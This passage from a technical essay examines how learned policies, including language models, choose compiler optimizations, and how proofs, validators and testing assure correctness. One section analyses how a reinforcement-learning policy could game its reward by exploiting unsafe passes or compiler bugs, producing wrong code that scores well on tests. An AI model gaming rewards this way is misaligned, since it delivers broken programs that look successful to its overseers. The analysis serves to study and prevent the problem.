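In one example, the model unrolled a sorting program's loops more aggressively and combined more operations. The program executed fewer instructions but ran 0.77% slower, because misses in the processor's fastest cache more than doubled. After two more rounds with more cautious settings, the program ran 2.8% faster than the `-O3` version.

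AutoPass's language model needs far fewer attempts than the conventional search tool OpenTuner, but OpenTuner did better on cBench when it had 500 attempts per program. Its average speedup on the PC processor was 1.057, compared with 1.040 for AutoPass without the fallback. With only three attempts, OpenTuner produced programs slightly slower than those compiled with `-O3`.

### Schedules for numerical code

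Machine-learning programs spend much of their time on a few operations, such as matrix multiplication, which a compiler can turn into nested loops. A schedule is a list of transformations that determines how these loops run. One of the most important transformations is tiling, which splits a large loop into smaller blocks so that each block's data fits in the processor's cache. Another is interchange, which swaps the order of nested loops.

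#### MLIR RL

MLIR is a framework for building compilers that use several levels of intermediate representation. In *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler*, Bendib, Aouadj and Baghdadi (2024) let an agent choose among tiling, interchange, running a loop in parallel, vectorization (processing several values with one instruction) and a rearrangement for convolutions, which are operations used in image processing.

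Each transformation may need parameters. With *N* nested loops and *M* possible tile sizes, the number of options at each step is

*M*<sup>*N*</sup> + *M*<sup>*N*</sup> + *N*! + 2.

With up to seven loops and five tile sizes, tiling and parallelization each have 5^7 options, interchange has 7! possible loop orders, and the transformations without parameters add 2, for a total of 161,292. A network that scored every option separately would be hard to train, so the network instead picks a transformation and then a tile size for each loop. For interchange, it swaps two neighbouring loops at a time, since repeated swaps can produce any order.

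A mask removes some of the agent's options. For example, the agent can use the convolution rearrangement only on convolutions, and vectorization always ends the schedule. The mask also sets a limit for practical reasons rather than legality. It allows only one parallelization step, because using several often produced so much code that compilation failed.

Bendib and colleagues chose Linalg, MLIR's format for linear algebra, partly because, they said, its transformations need no legality check afterwards. Parallel loops can still give wrong results. A loop that calculates one entry of a matrix product adds up a series of products. If several threads run parts of this loop and update the same sum without coordination, they can lose additions. Bendib and colleagues don't mention this case in their masking rules, so safety depends on other code to prevent or handle it.

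The agent's code ran 1.39 times as fast as TensorFlow's on average across 67 test operations. It was 7.55 times as fast for matrix multiplication but only 0.24 times as fast for pooling, which summarizes small areas of an image. In 54 cases, the agent matched the result of a long search through a restricted set of schedules.

A newer version by Tirichine, Ameur and colleagues (2026) adds a method called level pointers to reduce the number of choices for interchange. They also applied the system to whole machine-learning models and to particle physics simulation code.

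#### A small model that writes schedules

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write complete schedules for GPU programs. Each schedule is a list of edits in a restricted format. Each edit has a type, such as tiling, and refers to loops that earlier edits created. TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, applies the edits in order to the original program and rejects illegal ones.

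The format itself rules out some mistakes. To split a loop of 216 iterations into three nested loops, the model only writes the first two sizes, such as 54 and 1. A decoder calculates the third:

216 / (54 × 1) = 4.

If the model wrote 50 instead of 54, the answer would be 4.32, and the decoder would reject the edit. If the decoder accepts an edit, TVM still has to check whether it works on the program as changed by earlier edits. The model also writes explanations for its choices, but these don't affect the compiled program.

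The researchers first trained the model on 106,272 examples from TVM's own search. Some examples started from an unoptimized program, while others asked the model to improve an existing schedule. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on how far each schedule got:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, or the test crashes | 0 |
| Readable, but fails the format checks | 0.05 |
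| Passes these checks, but TVM can't replay it | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| TVM replays it, but the program doesn't compile | 0.15 |
| Compiles, but computes the wrong result | 0.35 |
| Correct | 1 plus a bonus for speed |

The lower rewards teach the model to avoid illegal schedules, but safety doesn't depend on the model learning this perfectly, because TVM also applies its checks after training.

On 116 new tasks, 91.27% of the model's schedules produced correct results, and 77.69% were both correct and more than ten times as fast as TVM's default schedule. The model typically took about one thirty-ninth as long as TVM's search and often found faster programs.

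Tang and colleagues compared the small model with much larger general-purpose models. The best of these, Anthropic's Opus 5, produced correct results in 64.01% of attempts. But the larger models wrote entire GPU programs in this test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the restricted format and how much from training. When all the models had to improve existing schedules in the restricted format, the small model was correct 92.01% of the time and Opus 5 45.81%, though only the small model had been trained on that format.

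The reward of 0.35 shows that the researchers had to allow for schedules that TVM accepts and compiles but that give wrong answers. They checked for these by comparing each schedule's output with the original program's on one randomly generated test per task. A schedule that is wrong only for other inputs could pass this test, so some of the 91.27% that passed could still be unsound.

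## How far the permitted transformations are assured

It would be convenient if a confined policy chose only among transformations that somebody had already proved correct. In the compilers most people use, most transformations have no such proof. The guarantee still needs its soundness premise, that every option on the list preserves the program's meaning, and engineers can have four kinds of grounds for believing it:

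- Proof: someone shows in advance that the transformation is correct for every program.
- Validation: a checker examines the result of each compilation and rejects it unless it can establish that the result is right.
- Testing: engineers run compiled programs on chosen inputs and compare the results.
- Long use: many people have relied on the transformation and reported the bugs they noticed.

A model that replaces a hand-written rule will make choices that nobody has tried before. Tests and long use are evidence mainly about choices already tried, while a proof or a validator can also cover new ones.

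### An unproved inlining rule in a proved compiler

CompCert is a C compiler for critical embedded software. Its developers proved most of it correct with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The main theorem, in CompCert's *Module Compiler*, is that if CompCert successfully compiles a program *P* into machine-level code *Q*, then *P* allows every behaviour of *Q*. The theorem doesn't guarantee that compilation succeeds, and CompCert may instead stop with an error.

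The proof covers inlining, but not the rule that decides what to inline. CompCert's *Module Inlining* declares that rule in one line:

```text
Parameter should_inline: inlining_info -> ident -> function -> bool.
```

`Parameter` declares `should_inline` without defining it. The declaration says only that `should_inline` takes information about the program, along with a function's name and code, and returns yes or no. The proof can't use any other fact about `should_inline`, so it holds whatever the answers are. The actual rule is written in OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and needs no proof. As with Cobalt's `choose`, a neural network could replace it without any change to the proof, but unlike Cobalt, CompCert is a complete compiler and can inline.

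Inlining works like this:

1. CompCert asks `should_inline` about each function whose code it has, and puts the functions that get a yes in a table.
2. Wherever the program calls a function in the table by name, proved code copies in the body.
3. While it expands that copy, it takes the function out of the table.

The third step ensures that the process ends under any policy. Under a policy that always inlines, the recursive function `count` gets one extra copy of its own body, and the call inside that copy is not inlined. The output can still be huge, because the same policy would inline every call in the earlier chain of 21 functions.

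Inlining also enlarges the memory block that a function uses for its local variables. If the block became too large, address calculations would overflow and the program would give wrong results. CompCert checks the final size and, if it is too large, stops with the message "Inlining: stack too big".

`should_inline` returns one answer per function, while MLGO's model returns one per call. A policy for individual calls would require changing the proved code.

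The main theorem also covers some choices of which passes to run. Users can switch four of CompCert's optimizations on or off, and the proof treats a pass that is off as one that returns the program unchanged. The theorem therefore holds for all 16 combinations, whether a person or a model picks them, but it covers only one order of passes. Most of the optional passes read and write the same IR, so the developers could probably prove other orders by rearranging the existing lemmas.

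### Checking every register allocation

In CompCert, unproved OCaml code produces the whole register allocation, including any spills. A checker in *Module Allocation* then compares the result with the input code. If the checker finds a problem, compilation ends with an error such as "invalid register allocation".

Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, explain why CompCert moved to a proved checker for register allocation. CompCert already had a proved allocator, but its spilling was very simple, storing a spilled value in memory after every calculation and loading it back before every use. This was acceptable on processors with many registers, but not on x86, which has few. Proving a more sophisticated strategy correct looked "daunting", so they proved the checker instead.

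The checker first makes sure that the two versions perform the same operations. The allocator may add instructions that move values around, and it may drop calculations whose results the program never uses. Then the checker works backwards through the function, keeping a list of equations that say which register or memory slot must hold which value. Here is a small example, with a correct and an incorrect allocation:

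```text
source            correct              incorrect
t = a * b         R1 = R2 * R3         R1 = R2 * R3
s = c + 1         R4 = R4 + 1          R1 = R4 + 1
return s + t      return R4 + R1       return R1 + R1
```

In the incorrect version, the last line requires `s` = R1 and `t` = R1. The line before it gives `s` and R1 the same new value, so the first equation holds. But that line doesn't change `t`, so the second equation is not guaranteed, and the checker rejects the allocation.

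In the correct version, the last line needs `s` = R4 and `t` = R1. The second line makes `s` = R4 true if R4 held `c` beforehand, and it does not change `t` or R1. The first line makes `t` = R1 true if R2 and R3 held `a` and `b`. At the start of the function, the remaining equations are `a` = R2, `b` = R3 and `c` = R4, which the checker compares with the registers in which callers pass the arguments. For a loop, the checker repeats the walk until the list of equations stops changing. It also accounts for overlapping registers, so writing to `al` invalidates an equation about `eax`.

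Because Rideau and Leroy proved the checker correct in Coq, the guarantee is as strong as it would be for a proved allocator. They note that they can now try new allocation algorithms "without having to re-do any proofs". A model could likewise be retrained without new proofs. It wouldn't need a mask for correctness, although without one it might waste many compilations on allocations that the checker rejects.

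The checker may reject a correct allocation that it can't verify, which leaves the user without a compiled program. A compiler with a learned allocator could still produce one by switching to a conventional allocator when the check fails.

Verimag's *The CompCert verified compiler* describes a version of CompCert that also validates instruction scheduling. Unproved code proposes a new instruction order, and a checker runs the original and reordered code symbolically, with names in place of numbers. In the twelve-instruction example, `a[0]` should end up as its original value plus `c`. If the new order stores `a[0]` before the addition, the two symbolic results differ, and the checker rejects the new order.

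### What CompCert's proof takes for granted

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything that must be correct for CompCert's theorem to mean what users think it means. CompCert has had bugs, some of which could produce wrong code without warning. One involved a program with two arrays called `t`, one of three bytes and one of four. The program declared another array with the size of the nearer `t`, which was four bytes. CompCert made the new array three bytes because it had misinterpreted the program before the proved passes ran.

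Coq has averaged about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger one in a way that hid a wrong optimization.

Two of their other points matter more for a learned policy. Proofs in Coq assume that a function always returns the same output for the same input, but OCaml code can keep a counter or use random numbers. They give a small example where a value is provably true in Coq but the running program computes false, because it calls such a function twice. They think this is unlikely to cause trouble in CompCert's register allocation, but they can't rule it out. A network with fixed weights and no randomness avoids this problem.

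CompCert's OCaml code avoids nearly all the language features that could corrupt memory, and the only outside C code it calls is in OCaml's standard library. Neural-network software is often written in C or C++, so CompCert would have to run it in a separate process, as CompilerGym does with its agents, for the proof to give the same assurance.

### Schedules that can't change the result

Halide is an image-processing language used in products such as Photoshop and Android phones. A programmer writes an algorithm, which defines the value of each pixel, and a schedule, which sets the order of the calculations and where the results go in memory. *Interactive Compiler Scheduling by Navigation* (Williams, Lubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharpening filter that takes 278.3 milliseconds with the default schedule and 1.02 milliseconds with an expert's. The filter has more than 10<sup>20</sup>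 valid schedules, even with only some of Halide's features.

Reinking, Bernstein and Ragan-Kelley (2022), in *Formal Semantics for the Halide Language*, proved that a program gives the same result under every valid schedule and never accesses memory outside its arrays. Their example is a function that adds neighbouring values:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + 1).

Suppose the user wants *f* for *x* from 0 to 5. The default schedule computes *g*(0) to *g*(6) first and then all of *f*. Another schedule splits *f* into two blocks of three that can run in parallel. Both blocks need *g*(3), so the program computes it twice. A third schedule uses instructions that process four values at once, so it computes eight values of *f* instead of six. The last two are meaningless because they depend on values of *g* that the program never computed, but they are outside the range the user requested.

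Ordinary proofs about loop transformations only cover reordering existing operations, so they don't apply to the second and third schedules. The general proof for confined policies compared each version of the program with the previous one, whereas Reinking and colleagues compare each version directly with the original algorithm, which doesn't specify the order of computation or where values are stored in memory. A schedule can therefore repeat work or do unnecessary work and still be correct, as long as the requested values are right.

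The theorem has two exceptions. It doesn't apply if the algorithm itself produces an error in the requested area, and the compiled program may stop at a failed check. Halide inserts such checks because it can't always work out in advance how large an array has to be. A compiler whose checks always failed would technically satisfy the theorem, so Reinking and colleagues also defined a minimum standard for how well the compiler must calculate these sizes.

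While working out the proof, they found several errors in Halide:

- Under schedules that do unnecessary work, a program could crash by dividing by zero at a point outside the requested area. Halide now defines integer division by zero as 0. This change invalidated dozens of rules that the compiler used to simplify expressions.
- The compiler could miscalculate which values a program needed when it used one array to look up positions in another, and the program could crash.
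- A missing check let the compiler run certain loops in parallel even though their conditions depended on values that the same loops were writing. The results could vary from run to run.
- A scheduling command for interleaving two calculations could put the steps of one of them in the wrong order, which caused crashes and garbled output. Few people used the command, and Halide's developers deprecated it.

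A learned model searching for fast schedules could have run into any of these bugs before they were fixed. The proof describes a mathematical model of Halide's core, so the compiler's code can still contain mistakes. The proof also leaves out some features, including those for GPUs.

The developers of Tiramisu also told Reinking and colleagues that the compiler had no safety checks for transformations that recompute values, like *g*(3) in the example. Tiramisu is the compiler whose exact legality check Tiwari and colleagues trained a network to imitate. The finding dates from 2022 or earlier, and the developers may have added the checks since. It still shows that an exact check for reordering may not cover everything a policy can choose.

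#### Exo, ATL and Shine

Other scheduling languages assure correctness in different ways. Exo, a language for programming specialized processors, analyses the program at each scheduling step and rejects a step that would change the result. Engineers can add new hardware instructions to Exo by describing what each one computes. According to *A Domain-Extensible Compiler with Controllable Automation of Optimisations* (2022), Exo then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, to check that the instruction does the same as the code it replaces. The check can't detect a mismatch between the engineer's description and the real hardware.

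*Exo 2* (Ikarashi, Qian and colleagues, 2024), the successor to Exo, lets users define their own scheduling operations. Users build these from a small set of basic steps that always preserve the program's behaviour, so the new operations preserve it too.

ATL, the subject of a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, schedules programs with rewrite rules. Williams and colleagues report that each rule has a machine-checked proof, as does the later translation into ordinary loops and assignments. The compiler Shine also uses rewrite rules, but its developers assume without proof that the rules are correct. A model could choose rewrites in the same way in both systems, but in Shine an incorrect rule could introduce an error into any program it is applied to.

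#### Valid and correct schedules

A compiler can accept a schedule as valid without guaranteeing that the output is right. Williams and colleagues built Voya, a tool that offers a person or a language model only those steps that can still lead to a valid schedule. They tested it with Claude Opus 5.5 on FuseFlow, a compiler for machine-learning models. The compiler rejected 9.3% of the schedules the model wrote directly and none of those it built with Voya.

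Unlike the other masks described so far, Voya's also hides legal steps that lead to a dead end. This avoids wasted attempts, but correctness still depends on the underlying compiler. Halide has the proof by Reinking and colleagues. For a compiler without such a proof, a schedule from Voya is as trustworthy as any other schedule it accepts.

### Tested and trusted: LLVM and GCC

Most of the passes in LLVM and GCC have no correctness proof, and neither compiler normally validates its output. Developers test the passes, and users trust them because the two compilers compile an enormous amount of software with few visible problems. Proofs like CompCert's have not scaled to compilers that support as many languages and processors as these do.

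The least assured step limits the assurance for the whole compilation. Even if someone proved LLVM's inliner correct, an unusual but legal inlining decision could still produce code that triggers a bug in a later pass.

Long use is some evidence that a compiler's transformations are correct. If a million representative compilations produce no miscompilation, the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million, because at a higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none (0.999997<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). But this applies only to compilations like those million, so it provides very little evidence about an order of passes that nobody has used.

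The table places the systems covered so far. Several of them combine more than one kind of assurance.

| System | What the policy chooses | Main assurance | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert inlining | functions to inline | proved | holds for every choice |
| CompCert register allocation | the whole allocation | validated | may reject a correct result |
| Cobalt | which legal changes to make | proved | can't express inlining |
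| ATL | rewrites | proved | – |
| Halide | schedule | proved for a model of the core | compiler's own code not covered |
| Exo | schedule | validated at each step | relies on descriptions of hardware |
| TVM | schedule | checked at each step, then tested | tests cover few inputs |
| Shine | rewrites | trusted | rules assumed correct |
| MLGO | calls to inline, registers to free | tested and trusted | later passes also unproved |
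| CompilerGym, LLVM passes | passes and their order | tested and trusted | at least two passes unsafe for some programs |
| CompilerGym, GCC options | options | tested and trusted | some options loosen the language's rules |
| Heureka | values returned inside LLVM | tested | some accepted values are unsafe |

TVM is a borderline case. It is supposed to reject any step that would change the result, but Tang and colleagues still had to account for the possibility that schedules it accepted might give wrong answers.

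### Bugs in unusual pass orders

A model that picks passes is likely to choose sequences that are not well tested. *CombCT Compiler Testing via Combinatorial Testing* (2026) notes that most compiler bugs occur in optimization, especially with particular sequences of passes, and that testers have paid little attention to this. Part of the reason is that most fuzzers, which test compilers with large numbers of generated programs, use fixed sequences of passes, as Zhou, Limpanukorn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles*.

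Compiler passes can be arranged in too many orders to test them all, but combinatorial testing can cover every order of each small group of passes. For example, one sequence of 100 passes and its reverse are enough to test every pair in both orders. Larger groups need more sequences, but still far fewer than testing every order of all the passes. CombCT applied this idea to the latest versions of GCC and LLVM and found 14 previously unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed or fixed 13. Some of the 14 may crash the compiler rather than make it produce wrong code.

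Other researchers look directly for cases where compilers produce wrong code. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) describes generating programs that meet the conditions for a particular optimization, rewriting each into an equivalent program and comparing the outputs of the two. In a preliminary evaluation, this method exposed five incorrect optimizations in GCC and LLVM.

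LLVM's developers have had a tool for the same problem, `bugpoint`, for years. The copy of LLVM's source code distributed with DIVINE, a program-checking tool, includes part of it. This code shuffles a list of passes, compiles a program with each new order and tests the result. When a test fails, it prints the command that reproduces the failure.

#### Replay and differential tests in CompilerGym

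CompilerGym has two checks of its own. The first, replay, saves the program and the list of actions, runs the actions again and compares the results. Cummins and colleagues used it to find that the output of the `-gvn-sink` pass could vary between runs, and they removed the pass for that reason.

The different outputs from `-gvn-sink` may all have been correct. But unpredictable output makes other checks less useful, because testing one output doesn't show that the next will work. Replay also won't detect a mistake that a pass makes the same way every time.

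The second check is differential testing, the method Heureka uses. CompilerGym also uses LLVM's sanitizers, which add code to a program to detect memory errors, conflicts between threads and undefined behaviour at run time.

These tests need programs that can run. According to CompilerGym's documentation, only the 23 programs in cBench qualify, and only partially, out of about 1.18 million in its fixed collections. The cBench programs are written in C, which has no exceptions, so the tests would be unlikely to show that `-lowerinvoke` breaks C++ programs that catch exceptions, however often an agent used it.

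### When wrong code earns a higher reward

Training could make a policy run into bugs more often than it would by chance, because one of the easiest ways to make a program smaller or faster is to delete something it needs.

CompilerGym's size rewards count only the instructions or bytes that a step saves. Suppose a program has a 40-instruction block that handles damaged files. If the program can never reach the block and a pass removes it, the agent earns 40. If the program can reach the block, but the agent picks `-lowerinvoke`, which makes it unreachable, and then a pass that deletes unreachable code, the agent earns at least as much even though the program is now broken. An agent that optimizes for speed could similarly favor `-loweratomic`, because atomic operations are usually slower than ordinary ones.

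Heureka provides a real example, because its largest saving from a single override came from removing calls that free memory.

Searching makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search tries 1,000 versions of a program and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If wrong versions were no smaller than the others, the winner would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. If a wrong version always beat the correct ones on size, the winner would be wrong whenever the search found one, which has a probability of

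1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

Real compilers are somewhere in between. Many bugs make the compiler crash, which earns no reward, and some make the output larger. The policy must also be able to choose the option that triggers the bug. In MLGO, a decision to inline or not would have to trigger a bug that makes the program smaller.

A policy trained on many programs should also be less likely to exploit a rare compiler bug than a search on one program. The search keeps the best version it finds, even if the saving depends on a bug. In training, a bug that affects one module in 10,000 has little effect on the average reward, so the policy is unlikely to learn to exploit it unless its inputs let it recognize the code that triggers the bug. But it can easily learn to use an unsafe pass that saves space in every program with exception handling.

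#### Validation during training

Training can withhold the reward when the output is wrong. Tang and colleagues did something similar by giving a much lower reward to schedules that computed the wrong result. The test also has to catch wrong code that the compiler accepts. *PassNet (2026)*, which deals with models that write the compiler passes themselves, describes flawed code that passed the test because it returned data left over in GPU memory.

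If tests catch 99 of every 100 wrong versions in the invented example, the chance that an undetected wrong version is chosen falls from 63% to about 1%. A project that compiles 1,000 programs this way could still expect about ten wrong ones. The remaining errors are also the ones the tests are worst at finding, such as a failure that appears only with two threads or an unusual input. If the model is trained against the same tests for long enough, training may make these errors more common, because they still earn the full reward.

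Tests during training also provide little evidence about programs outside the training set. Researchers can't use them on code that they can compile but not run, which includes most of CompilerGym's programs.

Another approach is to restrict the list of options, as AutoPass does by using only passes from LLVM's standard `-O3` sequence. This removes known hazards with few drawbacks, but the remaining passes can still contain bugs, and the model can still put them in an order that nobody has tested. Fixing the order would rule out the untested orderings, but it would also leave the model much less to improve.

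The assurance from a validator that runs at every compilation doesn't depend on the training set. CompCert's register-allocation checker examines the user's own code and covers every input to the program, so training a model only for speed would not reward an incorrect allocation that the checker rejects. An incorrect allocation could pass only through a mistake in the checker or in the proof's assumptions.

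## What a bad policy can still do

If every option on the list is sound, the compiler enforces the list, and compilation always ends, the proof for confined policies applies to any policy, even an untrained network or one that an attacker trained to do as much damage as possible. The output still refines the source program. If the source has no undefined behaviour and rejects wrong passwords, the policy can't make the compiled program accept one. It also can't add code that sends the user's files to a stranger.

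But refinement covers only the behaviour that the language defines. It doesn't cover how long the program takes, how much memory it needs or what data it leaves behind. The worst policy can therefore still do a lot of harm:

| Result | Can the worst policy cause it? | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Miscompilation | No | – |
| Slow or very large program | Yes | size limits, fallback to the old heuristic |
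| Crash because the stack is full | Yes | limits on stack frames |
| Extremely long compilation | Yes | limits on growth and repetition |
| Keys or passwords left in memory | Yes | wiping that the compiler may not remove |
| Running time that reveals a secret | Yes | passes proved not to add such leaks |
| New behaviour in a program with undefined behaviour | Yes | correcting the program, or defining the behaviour |
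| A different result among those the language allows | Yes | fixing the choice in advance |

### Time, size and memory

A policy that never inlines does limited damage, because the program is only about as slow as it would be with inlining turned off. A policy that always inlines can do much more. Consider a chain of functions in which each calls the next one twice:

```c
int f1(int x) { return f0(x) + f0(x + 1); }
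int f2(int x) { return f1(x) + f1(x + 1); }
int f3(int x) { return f2(x) + f2(x + 1); }
/* and so on */
```

Suppose each function, including `f0`, has 4 instructions apart from its calls, and later passes find nothing to simplify. If the compiler inlines every call, the size *T*(*k*) of function number *k* is its own 4 instructions plus two complete copies of the function below it:

*T*(0) = 4 and *T*(*k*) = 4 + 2*T*(*k* − 1), so *T*(*k*) = 4 × (2<sup>*k*+1</sup> − 1).

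| Last function | Instructions in the whole chain before inlining | Instructions in the last function afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `f5` | 24 | 252 |
| `f10` | 44 | 8,188 |
| `f20` | 84 | about 8.4 million |
| `f30` | 124 | about 8.6 billion |

At 4 bytes per instruction, the inlined `f30` would take up about 34 GB. The original program calls `f0` about a billion times when `f30` runs, and inlining writes out a copy of `f0` for each of those calls. If each call were inside an `if` whose condition is rarely true, the original could finish almost instantly, but the compiler would still have to produce all the copies.

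Hand-written rules can cause the same problem. *Exponential inlining in the Simplifier (again)*, a bug report for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, describes a chain like this one that ends at `f9`. The compiler at first inlined none of the calls. Then it reached a call to `f9` with constant arguments, which made inlining look worthwhile, and it inlined the whole chain into an expression nested 512 levels deep.

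LLVM has had similar bugs. In *[Inline] Unbounded inlining due to locally hot call sites*, nikic describes a chain in which each function calls the next one four times. The program makes the first call only once, but LLVM estimated that it ran often and therefore inlined the whole chain, ending with 256 calls to the last function.

Exponential inlining can stop compilation altogether. Popov (2021), commenting on a proposed fix for it in LLVM, reported that the problem had left developers unable to build the Rust compiler on some platforms.

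#### Running out of stack

Inlining can also make a correct program crash. When a program calls a function, it reserves memory for the function's local variables, called a stack frame, and releases it when the function returns. Suppose a function that calls itself has a 100-byte frame and sometimes calls an error reporter that needs 10,000 bytes. With 1,000 calls in progress, the program needs at most

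1,000 × 100 + 10,000 = 110,000 bytes.

If the compiler inlines the error reporter, each of the 1,000 frames may include its memory, and the program needs

1,000 × 10,100 = 10,100,000 bytes,

even if no error occurs. Linux commonly limits a program's main stack to about 8 MB, so this program would crash. C's rules don't mention the size of the stack, so the compiler has still followed them.

Torvalds (2008), the creator of Linux, described a similar case in an email about a kernel bug. The compiler had inlined a function with a large frame into a caller in a much deeper chain of calls. He wrote that this "can actually be a correctness issue". In June 2026, a kernel developer proposed a patch to stop the compiler from inlining a function because its caller's frame had reached 1,352 bytes, over a limit of 1,280. Laight (2026) asked in reply whether the patch would reduce total stack use or only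 silence the warning about frame size.

GCC's inliner limits stack frame growth, as *Optimizing real world applications with GCC Link Time Optimization* (2010) explains. In the forum post *Impact of stack size on inlining decisions*, a Sony engineer reported that Clang didn't seem to consider stack size and proposed a similar option. In the engineer's example, Clang inlined a function with an 8 MB array into a caller that only sometimes needed it. MLGO's cap on code growth wouldn't prevent this, because it counts IR instructions, and LLVM reserves the whole array with one instruction.

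#### Limits, fallbacks and proofs about cost

Conventional code can limit most of these problems, as MLGO's caps on code growth and repeated evictions do, but the limits have to be outside the policy. LLVM also guards against runaway inlining by multiplying the estimated cost of some calls that earlier inlining has exposed. This works with the hand-written heuristic, which compares the cost with a threshold, but a learned policy could inline those calls despite the higher estimate.

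In *approaches to the inliner blowing up*, LLVM developers point out that inlining calls with little benefit could use up a budget for total code growth before the compiler reaches the valuable ones. They also want a second run of the inliner to leave the program unchanged, so the compiler would have to record in the IR how much of the budget it had used.

For code size, a stronger fallback is to compile each module with both the model and the old heuristic and keep the smaller result. No module would then be larger than before, however bad the model was, but compilation would take at least twice as long. This is harder for speed, because someone has to run both versions on realistic inputs.

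Engineers can also prove that a particular policy performs reasonably well. Shyamsunder did this for a simplified inliner that considers only how inlined calls compete for space in the instruction cache. Each call switches between "inline" and "keep" whenever the other option would reduce its own delay. Every switch also lowers an overall measure that can't fall below zero, so the process must end. A machine-checked proof shows that the total delay is then at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. The proof also limits the number of switches. With *N* calls and *E* cache lines, there are at most

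*E*(*AN*<sup>2</sup> + *BN*)

switches, where *A* and *B* are the largest constants in the formula for delay. For 100 calls, 50 cache lines and constants of 1, that is 505,000 switches. The model leaves out most of what makes inlining useful, and it covers only functions that make no further calls that the compiler could inline.

Unlike the correctness guarantee, this bound applies only to one method of choosing. If engineers replaced that method with a neural network, they would need a new proof or a fallback.

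### Secrets left in memory

A correct optimization can also make a program less secure. D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, studied optimizations that preserve what a program computes but break a security guarantee in its source code. One involves a function that wipes a key after using it:

```c
void sign(void) {
    char key[32];
    read_key(key);
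    use_key(key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);   /* overwrite the key with zeros */
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, and C treats the array as gone once the function returns. The zeros are therefore a dead store, a write whose value the program never uses. Dead-store elimination deletes the call to `memset`:

```c
void sign(void) {
    char key[32];
    read_key(key);
    use_key(key);
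}
```

Both versions produce the same signature, but the second leaves the key in memory until something else overwrites it. An attacker who can read that memory through a bug elsewhere in the program could steal the key.

A correctness proof doesn't detect differences in the contents of abandoned memory. In CompCert's theorem, a program's behaviour consists only of whether it finishes, runs forever or does something undefined, and what input and output it performs (Blazy, 2019, *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*).

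A model that chooses passes could decide whether dead-store elimination runs at all. An inlining model can also affect whether wiping code is removed, because if that code is in a separate function, the compiler may not detect that its writes are useless until it inlines the call. D'Silva and colleagues also note that when the compiler inlines a password-handling function into a longer-running caller, the password is stored in the caller's frame and may stay there until the caller returns.

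Programmers can prevent the deletion with special functions such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`, but they have to remember to use them. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether removing dead stores has introduced a new leak, although checking that the removal is correct is relatively easy. They instead designed a cautious version of the optimization, which may keep some stores it could safely remove, and proved that it adds no leaks.

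### Running times that reveal a secret

If a program stops checking a password at the first wrong character, an attacker can time its responses and work out the password one character at a time. Cryptographic programmers avoid this kind of leak by writing constant-time code, in which neither the branches nor the memory addresses depend on a secret. For example, this function returns `x` or `y` depending on a secret bit:

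```c
uint32_t mask = create_bitmask(bit);   /* all ones if bit is 1, else 0 */
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

The program performs the same operations for both values of `bit`. But it computes the same result as `bit ? x : y`, and a compiler can recognize this and use a branch instead. The result is still correct, but the program's running time may now reveal the bit.

Whether this happens can depend on profitability decisions. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced several of these leaks to individual passes in LLVM and GCC. One was in the RSA code of BearSSL, a cryptographic library, which reads every entry of a table to hide which one it needs. In simplified form:

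```c
for (u = 1; u < n; u++) {
    mask = -EQ(u, secret);             /* all ones if they are equal */
    for (v = 1; v < len; v++)
        out[v] |= mask & table[u][v];
}
```

LLVM inlined `EQ` and recognized the mask as a choice between the table's value and 0. At that point, the code was still constant-time. Then loop unswitching, an optimization that moves a decision out of a loop, produced the equivalent of this:

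```c
for (u = 1; u < n; u++)
    if (u == secret)
        for (v = 1; v < len; v++)
            out[v] |= table[u][v];
```

The inner loop now runs only for the secret entry. When the researchers turned off loop unswitching, vectorization introduced a branch. When they turned off vectorization too, the back end replaced a constant-time instruction with a branch because its heuristic predicted the branch would be faster.

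In similar BearSSL code for another type of signature, loop unrolling helped later passes restore the constant-time arithmetic, and the code leaked without it. An unrolling policy could therefore create or prevent a leak even though neither its inputs nor its reward involves security.

#### How common the leaks are

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often ordinary compilers cause this problem. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM and seven optimization levels. They then ran each cryptographic algorithm eight times in an emulator, changing the secret key but keeping other inputs and random numbers fixed. Any difference in the branches taken or the memory addresses used therefore depended on the key. They filtered out leaks that were already in the source code.

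Of the 5,716 compiled binaries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. The leaks were less common on mainstream processors. One affected library was HACL\*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code had no such leaks. Not every leak would let an attacker recover a key, but eight runs could miss some leaks.

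These compilers leaked with their normal heuristics, so a learned policy wouldn't be replacing a leak-free one. Still, training for speed could make leaks more common. Constant-time code deliberately does work that the output doesn't require, so a version that skips some of it may earn a higher reward. Tests that compare outputs wouldn't catch the leak, because the output is still correct.

Installing a retrained model is a compiler upgrade, so it could also introduce leaks into code that was safe with the previous model. Simon, Chisnall and Anderson warned in a 2018 paper, quoted by the cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2024), that upgrading a compiler can create a timing leak in code that used to be safe.

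#### Requiring more of each option

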